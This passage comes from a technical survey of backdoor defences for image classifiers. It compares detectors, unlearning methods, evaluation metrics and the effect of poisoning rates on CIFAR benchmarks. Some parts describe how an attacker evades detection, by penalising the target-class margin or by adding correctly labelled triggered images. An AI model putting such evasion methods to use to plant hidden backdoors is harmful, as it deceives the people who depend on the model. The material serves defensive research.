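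An attacker who controls training can hide from MM-BD by penalising large margins for the target class and rewarding them for the other classes. A model trained this way kept an ASR of 96% and passed the test with a p-value of 0.34. The attack required about 640 minutes of extra training, compared with 35 for an ordinary model.

### Class subspace orthogonalisation

A class can have a large margin just because it is easy to recognise. For example, if frogs are distinctive and the backdoor is weak, the frog class may have a larger margin than the target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) addresses this by searching for a pattern that scores highly for a class without using its ordinary features.

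Their reasoning also starts from a linear network. They assume that the weights of a clean class are a combination of its training images, so an input at right angles to all those images scores zero for the class. The target class has an additional term, αb, from a poisoned image b. Part of that term lies outside the space spanned by the clean images, so an input at right angles to them can still score above zero for the target class, and only for that class, by matching that part. Here α measures how strongly the poison has affected the weights, and fewer poisoned examples would plausibly make it smaller.

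In a real network, the defender uses about ten clean images per class to learn a mask that keeps the features of the last convolutional layer needed to recognise that class. The search then maximises the margin minus a penalty. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the features of the trial input and the masked features of the clean images, with negative values counted as zero. It can also be added to other detectors, and it raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate for BadNets from 90% to 100%.

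For each attack, Yang and colleagues chose the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR of roughly 90%. They repeated four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 10%. The input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image, and Bpp reduces the number of colours. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the detector found the backdoor and identified the right class. CSO stands for class subspace orthogonalisation.

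| Attack | Low rate | ASR at low rate | MM-BD, low rate | MM-BD, 10% | MM-BD with CSO, low rate | MM-BD with CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 84.5 | 90 | 98 | 88 | 96 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 91.7 | 76 | 88 | 84 | 96 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 88.5 | 30 | 78 | 76 | 100 |
| Bpp | 1% | 99.6 | 0 | 66 | 36 | 88 |

Every attack was easier to detect at a poisoning rate of 10%. Yang and colleagues remark that the papers introducing the older detectors used much higher poisoning rates and reported much higher detection rates. UNICORN, which searches for several kinds of trigger, detected 95% of BadNets models at a poisoning rate of 5% in its own paper, but only 54% at 0.1% in Yang and colleagues' paper.

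The ASR at 10% is not reported, so for three of the attacks the improvement could come from a stronger backdoor. But Bpp already succeeded 99.6% of the time at 1%, so a higher ASR cannot explain why MM-BD went from detecting none of the Bpp models to detecting two thirds. For the label-consistent attack, a rate of 10% means every training image of the target class carries the trigger, which is an unusually easy case for a detector.

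Backdoors can be detectable even at a low poisoning rate. When BadNets poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images), MM-BD detected 82% of the backdoored models and Neural Cleanse detected 90%. Yang and colleagues also measured the similarity between the features of triggered images and those of clean target-class images. For BadNets it was 0.32, compared with 0.56 among the clean images. For Bpp the figures were 0.63 and 0.73. Triggered and clean images can therefore have quite distinct features at a very low rate, and the type of trigger seems to matter at least as much as the poisoning rate.

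Adding poison can make detection harder. Yang and colleagues designed a mixed-label attack that, like the earlier TaCT attack, relabels triggered images from one source class and leaves those from other classes correctly labelled. When they kept the relabelled images at 0.1% of the training set and raised the share of correctly labelled triggered images from none to 0.3%, the detection rate of MM-BD with CSO fell from 96% to 46%, while the ASR fell only from 92% to 89%. The total poisoning rate quadrupled, but the extra images taught the network to respond to the trigger in images from fewer classes.

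### Unlearning a synthesised perturbation

I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), the method of Zeng, Chen and colleagues, skips detection and does not look for a target class. It searches for one perturbation δ that makes the network misclassify as many clean images as possible, while training the network to resist it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

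Ordinary adversarial training solves a similar problem but computes a separate perturbation for each image. I-BAU adds the same perturbation δ to every image because a trigger must work on any image. Neural Cleanse can be seen as a version of I-BAU that solves the inner problem once per class and then retrains.

The simplest algorithm would alternate between finding the worst δ and updating the weights as if δ were fixed. Over 20 runs this gave erratic results. Treating δ as fixed is justified only if the search has found the true maximum, which it rarely does in a neural network. I-BAU therefore accounts for how δ would change with the weights:

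$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)=\frac{\partial H}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial H}{\partial\delta},\qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}=-\Big(\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2H}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

The expression for ∂δ/∂θ comes from the implicit function theorem, and an iterative solver approximates it without inverting the matrix. The theorem requires ∂H/∂δ to be zero, but the correction then vanishes, so the formula is only approximate whenever the correction has any effect. Zeng, Chen and colleagues argue that the method can work despite this, as other optimisation methods do with rough estimates of curvature. In their tests, the ASR fell faster and more smoothly than with simple alternation. One round brought it below 20% for single-target attacks. This took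 about 7 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 for Neural Cleanse.

Most of the experiments used a 20% poisoning rate, but the paper also reports results at lower rates for the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. DeepInspect trains a separate network to generate the triggers for all classes, and TABOR is a version of Neural Cleanse with extra constraints on the patch.

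| Poisoning rate | No defence | Neural Cleanse | DeepInspect | TABOR | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 49.3 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 99.9 | 5.6 | 10.4 | No trigger found | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 98.6 | 12.9 | 20.2 | No trigger found | 13.1 |

All four methods did worse at 0.5% than at 20%, although the undefended ASR barely changed. The decline was small for Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, and Zeng, Chen and colleagues regard an ASR near 10% as no better than chance with ten classes. At 20%, they also stopped I-BAU once its clean accuracy had fallen about as far as the best rival defence's, a stopping rule that a defender could not use. Wu and colleagues likewise suggest that heavier poisoning makes the backdoor easier for I-BAU to find, though I-BAU worked fairly well at all five rates they tested.

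I-BAU's objective does not require δ to resemble the trigger, so the search can produce a perturbation that is unrelated to the backdoor if it causes more errors. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU), another of the defences that Wu and colleagues tested, narrows the search by comparing the network under repair with a frozen copy of the backdoored original. It looks for small changes to clean images that make both networks give the same wrong label. An attack that still works after the repair must fool both networks in this way, whereas many ordinary perturbations fool only one. SAU then trains the network under repair to stop giving that label. The changes can differ from image to image, which suits triggers that also vary between images.

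BTI-DBF starts from the clean features instead. It learns a mask that separates the features needed to classify clean images from the rest, then trains a generator to alter images so that the clean features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The altered images should contain something close to the trigger, and the defender takes the class that the network most often assigns them as the target. The defender can then train the network on these images with correct labels to unlearn the backdoor.

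The search always produces a target class, even on a clean model. Yang and colleagues added a threshold to correct this, but at its lower setting BTI-DBF still flagged every clean CIFAR-10 model. Its 72% detection rate for BadNets at a 0.1% poisoning rate therefore measures only how often it identified the right class. At the stricter setting, it detected 12% and still flagged 60% of clean models. Like CSO, BTI-DBF relies on clean and backdoor features being separable. Li and colleagues found that triggers were easier to recover using the network produced by RNP's unlearning stage, so this stage may offer another way to expose the backdoor.

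### How the poisoning rate affects the search

Unlike a data filter, a search for the trigger never examines the training set, so the share of the target class that is poisoned can affect it only through the trained network. More poisoned examples should strengthen the trigger's association with the target class, so that a weaker or incomplete version of the trigger activates the backdoor. The smallest successful patch would then shrink, as in the invented example, where a patch of 14 pixels was detected but one of 42 was not. With few poisoned examples, the network might respond only to the exact trigger, and a search that starts from noise would have little to guide it.

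Wu and colleagues tested part of this idea by attacking networks with triggers that differed from those used in training. They moved the BadNets patch to another corner or the centre, and varied the strength of the Blended picture (from 0.01 to 0.4) and of the SIG pattern. The altered triggers generally worked better at higher poisoning rates. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one at the bottom. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. With Blended and SIG, triggers stronger than the original usually worked, while weaker ones often did not.

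These results support the claim that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor more general, but they do not show that a general backdoor is easier to reconstruct, since Wu and colleagues did not compare reconstructed triggers at different poisoning rates. If a network responds to the patch in several places, the search has more possible solutions, but none of them need be smaller than the original patch. A search can also find a backdoor learned from very few examples, as it did in the BadNets models with only 50 poisoned images. A small patch in a fixed place may be easy to find even if the network responds to no other version of it. The mixed-label attack is consistent with the idea that generality matters, because its extra images made the backdoor more selective and harder to detect.

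For Neural Cleanse, repair need not follow the same trend as detection. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR after its repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply, much as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. Since the repair is a form of fine-tuning on mostly clean images, some of its success at high rates may have little to do with the reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning the same networks with and without that trigger in the images, at each poisoning rate, would separate the two effects.

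## How a defence is scored and what it costs an unpoisoned model

Most of the results so far describe a defence by the attack success rate (ASR) that remains and the clean accuracy lost. Both also depend on the network the defence started from, which changes with the poisoning rate. The scores can therefore vary with the poisoning rate even when the defence works equally well at every rate.

### Robust accuracy and the defence effectiveness rating

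A low ASR means only that the network rarely assigns triggered images to the target class. If a repaired network classifies a triggered image of a dog as a cat instead of the target class, the attack has failed but the classification is still wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to their true class, so this error lowers it.

ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100%, and any shortfall is the share of triggered images classified as neither the attacker's target class nor the correct one. At a 5% poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues found that the shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They suggest that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more classes. Ordinary mistakes must explain part of the shortfall, since an unpoisoned network classifies only 58% of Tiny ImageNet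 correctly. But they cannot explain all of it, because the shortfall is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 even though clean accuracy is higher.

The defence effectiveness rating (DER), which first appeared in the paper on FT-SAM, combines ASR and clean accuracy in one score:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{acc}})+1}{2}.$$

Here Δ_ASR and Δ_acc are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy after the defence, as fractions of 1. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and the highest possible score is 1.

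Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% and doesn't affect clean accuracy. If the undefended ASR was 99%, the drop is 0.94 and the DER is (0.94 + 1)/2 = 0.97. If the undefended ASR was 30%, the drop is 0.25 and the DER is 0.625. The final network is equally safe in both cases, but the defence gets a higher DER when the original attack was stronger.

The best possible DER is (1 + A)/2, where A is the undefended ASR. A perfect defence against WaNet on CIFAR-10 would score 0.58 at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 0.99 at 10%, given the undefended ASRs that Min and colleagues measured. A defence's average DERs at different poisoning rates are therefore not directly comparable, but two defences can be compared if their averages cover the same backdoored networks.

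DER also gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of clean accuracy. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) reduced a network with 0.5% poisoning to 14% clean accuracy and an ASR of zero, which would have given it a DER of 0.61. A perfect defence against WaNet at the same poisoning rate would score lower.

Clean accuracy can hide damage to individual classes because it is an average over all of them. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired a CIFAR-100 network with D3, a method that moves the weights away from their backdoored values. The ASR fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, yet the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repeats. With 100 equally sized classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by 0.25 points, and gains in other classes more than made up for it. The damaged classes varied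 with the repair method and the attack, and they were not always the target class.

### Running the defence on an unpoisoned twin

A defence that lowers a backdoored network's clean accuracy might lower it just as much in a network without a backdoor. To separate this loss from the loss caused by removing the backdoor, the October 2026 study *TARE* trains a twin for each backdoored network, with the same architecture, training procedure and random seed but almost no poison. Both networks then go through the same defence. The study calls the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

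BackdoorBench's software does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins contain ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The study accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. With ten poisoned images, Blended's twins had an ASR of 11% to 16%, so its final twins contain only one. Using no poisoned images changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

The next table gives the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, averaged over eleven runs. Drops in clean accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative value is a gain. The row for Neural Cleanse covers only the eight runs in which it removed the backdoor.

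| Defence | Cost on the poisoned network | Cost on the twin (tare) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural attention distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| Shared adversarial unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 9.39 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), ruined the twin because nearly all the examples it unlearned were clean. Across several attacks, ABL ruined 41 of 50 twins.

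Fine-pruning does not appear to lower the poisoned network's clean accuracy, but it lowers the unpoisoned network's by a percentage point. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) lowers clean accuracy almost twice as much in the unpoisoned network as in the poisoned one, largely because the unpoisoned network starts higher. Poisoning had already lowered clean accuracy to about 91.6%, compared with 93.7% for the unpoisoned network. SAU reduced the poisoned network's accuracy to about 90.3% and the unpoisoned network's to 91.0%, which was still higher.

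Subtracting the tare from a defence's accuracy loss on a poisoned network does not reliably give the loss due to removing the backdoor, because the poisoned and unpoisoned networks may differ before the defence is applied. *TARE* tested this with clean networks whose accuracy had been lowered by mislabelling some training images or leaving some out. The defences repaired much of the damage from mislabelling but not the damage from missing data. The subtraction then gave a negative remainder for mislabelling and one near zero or slightly positive for missing data, although neither network had a backdoor. The study therefore reports the tare alongside the uncorrected accuracy loss.

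The tare matters most to a defender who doesn't know whether a model is poisoned. If the chance of a backdoor is π, the expected cost of applying a defence is

$$(1-\pi)\times\text{tare}+\pi\times\text{cost on the poisoned network}.$$

Based on the figures in the table, fine-tuning scores better than fine-pruning when π is below about 43%, and worse above that. Similar reversals were not statistically significant on WaNet or Blended.

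Neural Cleanse is a special case because it repairs a network only if its detector finds a backdoor. In a separate test with the study's own code, repair lowered accuracy by 0.8 points in poisoned networks, but by 3.4 points in clean networks when it was applied regardless of the detector's result. A clean network has no small trigger to find, so the search produces a large, diffuse pattern, and training the network to ignore that pattern does more harm. The detector wrongly flagged four of 14 clean networks for repair.

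Abad and colleagues recommended testing defences on unpoisoned networks, which most of the papers they reviewed do not discuss. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy after I-BAU averaged 39.6% with no attack and between 38% and 40% at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. Without an attack, accuracy was close to 70% after several other defences, so most of the accuracy loss from I-BAU had little to do with poisoning. They used default settings throughout, and tuning might have reduced the loss.

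### A learning rate that never fell

Training usually lowers the learning rate gradually, which lets the network settle and raises its final accuracy. BackdoorBench does this by default over 100 epochs. *TARE* found that three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, use a different schedule that first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, when training ends, so the rate never falls. The original code for these attacks makes the same reduction but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs, so the reduction takes effect.

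The resulting networks are under-trained. On the public leaderboard, they were the three least accurate in 30 of 31 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at poisoning rates of 5% or less. Fine-tuning such a network partly finishes its training, so a defence can appear to improve clean accuracy while removing the backdoor.

To confirm the cause, the study swapped only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets. The table shows the twin's accuracy before any defence and the average tare for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation, over eleven runs.

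| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy (%) | Tare (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (as shipped) | 91.50 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls | 94.18 | 0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls (as shipped) | 93.71 | 0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls | 91.09 | −2.08 |

The learning-rate schedule predicted whether a defence harmed or helped the model in 131 of 132 combinations of run and defence. The schedule also affected how well the defences removed backdoors. The three defences reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to 5% or less in all 33 tests when the learning rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it did not.

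DER counts any rise in clean accuracy as zero, so it does not show these apparent gains. Within a single attack, all defences start from the same network, so the fault hardly affects their ranking. It matters when a paper averages across attacks or claims that a defence does not reduce clean accuracy. The study reviewed 48 papers proposing defences, and in two of them that claim depended on these networks.

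The paper that introduced two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD), which prunes by weight changes, reported an average clean accuracy of 91.70% on CIFAR-10, above the undefended 91.34%. Without the two under-trained networks, that average gain becomes a loss. Re-running TSBD's published code on WaNet's unpoisoned twin raised clean accuracy by 1.11 points with the shipped schedule and lowered it by 2.59 points with a schedule in which the learning rate fell. The paper on the CGD defence claimed a gain of 3.4% on WaNet. That network's unpoisoned twin gained 2.43 points with the shipped schedule and lost 0.41 with the falling learning rate.

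The benchmark's 2022 paper states that attacks in which the attacker controls training are exempt from the default schedule, and it lists these reductions for WaNet and the input-aware attack. An attacker who builds the model could well deliver an under-trained one, and fine-tuning would then bring a real benefit. But that benefit would come from extra training, so we can infer little from it about how much removing a backdoor harms a model.

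The poisoning rate can also lower a network's starting accuracy. When the study raised the rate for BadNets from 5% to 20%, the reported accuracy loss shrank for all eight defences. The twin has almost no poison at any rate, so its loss could not explain the change. Reporting only the loss on poisoned networks could therefore make a defence seem gentler at high rates. The pattern did not hold for Blended, where starting accuracy did not fall in the same way.

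The schedule reversal also appeared at a 5% poisoning rate, on CIFAR-100, and in a second toolkit. At 1%, most of the attacks did not plant a working backdoor, so the study voided those tests and counted its predictions for them as failed. It therefore has no usable measurement of how much defences degrade poisoned networks at low poisoning rates. All its image experiments used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and either VGG19 or one of three closely related residual networks. It did not test larger images or vision transformers.

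### Pruning thresholds that use the attack's success rate

BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries many pruning thresholds and keeps those that leave clean accuracy within 10% of its original value. It then picks the one with the lowest ASR on triggered test images. A real defender has no such images, so could not make this choice.

On an unpoisoned twin, the ASR is already below 1%, so the rule chooses between thresholds based on tiny chance differences. ANP often prunes very little, and the twin's accuracy loss ranged from zero to 8.8 points between runs. When *TARE* replaced the rule with one that never used the ASR, the twin's average accuracy loss from ANP rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points for BadNets and from 1.8 to 6.8 points for WaNet.

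Backdoor removal may also be less effective. In the study's own set-up, with 5% poisoning, ANP pruned as much as it could while losing no more than two points of accuracy on the defender's images. This removed the BadNets backdoor from only three of 14 networks and left an average ASR of 51%. BackdoorBench's rule succeeded in all eleven of its runs, although differences in training may explain part of the gap.

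Wu and colleagues report that pruning settings strongly affect both ASR and clean accuracy. Seeing the ASR probably helps more as the poisoning rate falls. If ANP ranks neurons poorly at low rates, fewer thresholds will remove the backdoor without ruining the network, and a defender who can't test for the backdoor is more likely to miss them. The benchmark's results for ANP at low rates may therefore be better than a defender could achieve.

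### The size of the clean defence set

The size of the clean defence set affects both how much accuracy a network loses and how well the defence removes a backdoor. *TARE* varied this size for two defences on CIFAR-10, using BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. The table shows how many points of accuracy networks with no backdoor lost, and in how many poisoned networks the defence reduced the ASR to 5% or less.

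| Clean set, as a share of the training data | Fine-pruning: cost | Fine-pruning: removed | Fine-tuning: cost | Fine-tuning: removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning became cheaper with more clean data because the network could better recover from losing 30% of its channels. Fine-tuning cost most at intermediate sizes. With a fixed number of epochs, a larger set means more training steps, which change the network more, and only a much larger set resembles the original training data closely enough to avoid harm. (A defender with the whole training set in clean form would simply retrain.)

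Fine-tuning may fail at low poisoning rates partly because it has too little clean data. Min and colleagues found that it failed against dirty-label attacks at rates below 10%, but they used a clean set of only 2% of the training data, and a larger set might lower that threshold. Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate with the clean set fixed at 5%, while the sweep above varied the size of the clean set at a 5% poisoning rate. An experiment that varied both would show how much clean data a defender needs at each rate.

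### Variation between runs

Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, using ResNet-18 and a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of them. A single run at this rate could make such a defence look much better or worse than it usually is. They repeated runs only in this configuration, so their results don't show whether the ASR varies less at higher rates. That seems likely, since the choice of images to poison affects the undefended ASR much more at 1% than at 10%.

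Some variation remains even at 10%. In three of eleven runs with BackdoorBench's shipped settings, WaNet reached an undefended ASR of 37%, 64% and 75%, compared with at least 94% in the others. Clean accuracy was normal in all three, so only a test with triggered images would have shown that the attacks were weak. A perfect defence would have had a DER of 0.68 in the weakest run and 0.99 in the strongest. Repeating the experiment and reporting the undefended ASR for each run would reveal this variation, but Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit it.

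## How defences compare across poisoning rates

Two large studies have each tested many defences at several poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues conclude from BackdoorBench that heavier poisoning can be easier to defend against, while Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the rate rises. The measurements conflict much less than the conclusions, partly because the studies used datasets with different numbers of classes and averaged over different attacks.

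### Trends in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues plotted the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after each defence at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%, using PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate for most attacks. It also rose after activation clustering, spectral signatures, decoupling-based defence (DBD), channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), D-BR and D-ST. The last two separate poisoned from clean examples by how sensitive each example's features are to image transformations.

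As the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate (ASR) after ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation (NAD) and Neural Cleanse rose at first and then dropped sharply. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and I-BAU kept the ASR fairly low at all five rates, except against a few attacks. The ASR showed no consistent trend after EP and BNP, two pruning methods that compare the distributions of neurons' activations.

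The rising curves are hard to interpret because a defence that did nothing would also produce one. Wu and colleagues attribute most of them to the larger number of poisoned examples that a filter misses at higher rates. The settings for spectral signatures support this explanation. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, lists an 85th-percentile cut-off that they used at every rate. If the filter applies this cut-off to each class, as the original method does, it deletes 15% of the images under each label.

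At a 1% poisoning rate, the target label has 5,500 images, of which 500 are poisoned, and the filter can delete 825. At 5%, the label has 7,500 images, of which 2,500 are poisoned, and the filter can delete 1,125, so at least 1,375 poisoned images remain even with a perfect ranking. The quota becomes too small to remove every poisoned image at a rate of about 1.8%. On CIFAR-100, where each class has a tenth as many clean images, the same quota would become too small at about 0.18%.

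CLP's trend needs a different explanation because CLP doesn't use the training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier poisoning ties more neurons to the backdoor, making it harder to prune them all without losing clean accuracy. The magnitude-based pruning test counts against this for BadNets, since removing 30 filters was enough even at a 20% poisoning rate. CLP's trend may partly reflect the attacks becoming stronger.

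The supplement also reports repeat runs with five random seeds. Most of the trends barely changed, but two defences varied widely. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) was erratic at low poisoning rates because the 1% of examples that it isolates contained very different amounts of poison from run to run. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only after detecting a backdoor, and its detector found the backdoor in some runs but missed it in others. Its average ASR at a given poisoning rate therefore depends heavily on how often the detector succeeded.

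The trends also depend on the network. After NAD, the ASR of BadNets kept rising with the poisoning rate on DenseNet-161, but rose and then fell on VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large. *TARE* found that a faulty learning-rate schedule left the networks for three of the benchmark's attacks under-trained, so the curves for those attacks are less reliable.

ANP's good results at low rates seem to contradict the pruning experiments of Li and colleagues, in which ANP failed badly against BadNets at 1% and 0.5%. At least three things could explain the discrepancy. BackdoorBench gave ANP 2,500 clean images, while Li and colleagues gave it 500. The benchmark also uses the ASR to choose ANP's pruning threshold. Finally, its curves show only the ASR, so they hide any loss of clean accuracy.

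### Results on CIFAR-100

Abad and colleagues tested BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, a dirty-label attack whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation. They used three convolutional networks and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They chose poisoning rates of 1% and 5% because these are the most common in the literature. They added 0.5%, which only 5% of the defence papers they reviewed had used, and 20%, which 10% had used. They completed 2,798 runs across three datasets.

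The next table gives their CIFAR-100 results in per cent, averaged over attacks and networks.

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% | ASR, 1% | ASR, 5% | ASR, 20% | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 0.5% | Clean accuracy, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 66.8 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 98.7 | 82.4 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Compatibility clustering | 55.9 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
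| Scale-Up | 48.6 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 84.3 | 62.4 | 62.2 | 55.5 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 9.1 |
| AIBD | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 23.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| CBD | 30.4 | 46.0 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 44.1 | 48.0 | 40.6 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 68.3 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 71.6 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
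| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 55.3 | 55.2 | 48.4 |

BadExpert and Scale-Up screen inputs when the model is in use. Compatibility clustering and Metasift examine the training data, and Metasift picks out a subset that is likely to be clean. With PDB and the non-adversarial backdoor, the defender plants a backdoor of their own. Trap and Replace confines the attacker's backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces. CBD is applied during training and AIBD after it.

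The ASR rises steadily with the poisoning rate for the first six defences in the table. It hardly changes for I-BAU, has no clear trend for CBD, and is lower at 20% than at 0.5% for NAD, PDB, and Trap and Replace. The conclusion that robustness declines therefore fits some of these defences well, especially the filters, but not all of them. The drop in NAD's average is consistent with BackdoorBench.

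Networks defended with Metasift and AIBD reach at most 13% and 4% clean accuracy, respectively, so they hardly work with or without an attack, even though the defences appear effective at low poisoning rates. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences by using default settings.

ABL's clean accuracy fell from 70.0% at a 0.5% poisoning rate to 17.9% at 20%. With no attack, it was 79.9%, the same as the average for undefended, unpoisoned networks in the study. This is odd because ABL always isolates and unlearns some examples, and it ruined most of the unpoisoned networks in *TARE*. The unlearning stage may not have taken effect in the no-attack runs. If so, the drop between no attack and 0.5% poisoning reflects the unlearning as well as the attack.

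### How much of the rise comes from stronger attacks

To know whether a defence gets worse, we need the attack success rate (ASR) without it at each poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues report this ASR for each attack and network, but not for each poisoning rate. The next table gives their CIFAR-100 figures in per cent.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
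| AdvDoor | 100.0 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 95.8 |
| BadNets | 99.3 | 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Blended | 49.6 | 51.2 | 37.0 | 99.5 |
| WaNet | 45.3 | 47.9 | 34.2 | 45.5 |
| Narcissus | 82.4 | 84.0 | 61.3 | 47.2 |

Without a defence, AdvDoor and BadNets have an average ASR close to 100%, so they must work at every poisoning rate. Blended and WaNet average about 50% or less on the convolutional networks. These averages probably combine weak attacks at a 0.5% poisoning rate with much stronger ones at 20%, as Min and colleagues' results for WaNet on CIFAR-10 suggest.

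That rise can be estimated roughly by using the ASR under compatibility clustering, which goes from 56% to 95% in the earlier table, in place of the missing undefended ASR. Abad and colleagues note that this defence often preserves clean accuracy without lowering the ASR. Its ASR averages 74.2% over the four rates, close to the 73.7% average of the undefended figures.

| Defence | Estimated drop in ASR at 0.5% (points) | Estimated drop in ASR at 20% (points) |
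|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 15 | 0 |
| Metasift | 48 | 27 |
| Scale-Up | 7 | 11 |
| I-BAU | 31 | 69 |
| NAD | 24 | 70 |
| PDB | 22 | 74 |

By this estimate, spectral signatures and Metasift do get worse as the poisoning rate rises. Scale-Up barely works at either rate, and its ASR rises mostly because the attacks themselves get stronger. I-BAU, NAD and PDB remove far more of the backdoor at 20% than at 0.5%. The estimate is crude, because a few failed or unfinished runs could shift any of these averages, but the differences for I-BAU, NAD and PDB are large.

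Abad and colleagues write that researchers typically test low poisoning rates and that this biases results in favour of defences. This is plausible for filters, but fine-tuning and backdoor detection tend to work worse at low rates, so testing at those rates probably biases results against them.

### A change in the mix of attacks

The averages at low and high poisoning rates cover different attacks. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, so it can poison at most 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set. Abad and colleagues could therefore include it at 0.5% and 1% but not at 5% or 20%. They found that it evaded most of the defences that left clean accuracy intact.

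Dropping an attack that a defence cannot stop lowers the defence's average ASR, even if nothing else changes. Suppose that NAD has no effect on Narcissus, which has an average undefended ASR of 68.7%. Suppose also that NAD leaves the other four attacks with an ASR of 22.75% at every rate, which is its average at 5% and 20%. The average over all five attacks is then

$$\frac{4\times 22.75+68.7}{5}=31.9\% .$$

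NAD's measured average ASR was 32.0% at a 0.5% poisoning rate and 33.2% at 1%, so removing Narcissus could account for nearly all of the fall. For PDB, the same calculation predicts 30.8%, while the measured values were 34.3% and 36.7%, so the removal accounts for most of the fall but not all.

This inference is based on averages, and results for each attack at each rate could contradict it. If it is right, NAD's ASR against the other four attacks is roughly flat across poisoning rates on CIFAR-100, so these data do not reproduce the sharp drop that Wu and colleagues found. NAD would still have a larger effect at high rates, because it would hold the ASR steady while the attacks got stronger.

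### The same rate on different datasets

At a 1% poisoning rate, poisoned samples make up 9% of the target class on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100. For ordinary dirty-label attacks, the poisoning rates in BackdoorBench's CIFAR-10 tests correspond to shares of 1% to 50%, and those in Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests correspond to shares of 33% to 95%. The two ranges overlap only between 33% and 50%, and most of the CIFAR-100 tests use shares of 50% or more, which matters if a filter's success depends on the share.

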